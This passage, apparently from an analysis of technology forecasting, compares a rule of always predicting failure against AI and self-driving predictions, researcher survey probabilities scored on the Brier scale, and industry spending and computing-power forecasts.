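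| All | 64 | 44% | 67% |

Brooks lists 20 predictions about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by 2025, and by his count none came true, so the rule would have been right about all 18. He chose which predictions to include, but the result is consistent with the 92% for company and consultancy claims.

The rule does worse against people who state probabilities. Giving each of the 32 tasks in the 2016 survey no chance of being achieved by February 2023 would have scored 0.31 on the Brier scale, where lower is better, compared with 0.21 for the researchers.

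The rule was completely wrong about 15 of the 64 claims, and seven of those 15 were about general AI and computing power. Someone who followed it in 2018 would have expected no machine to pass for a person in conversation and no single system to handle many kinds of task. They would also have failed to predict the first driverless taxis and the growth in AI spending that IDC and Frost & Sullivan forecast correctly.

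Extending recent trends would have corrected the errors about spending, but Brockman used the same method for his spoken forecast of computing power, which was far too high.
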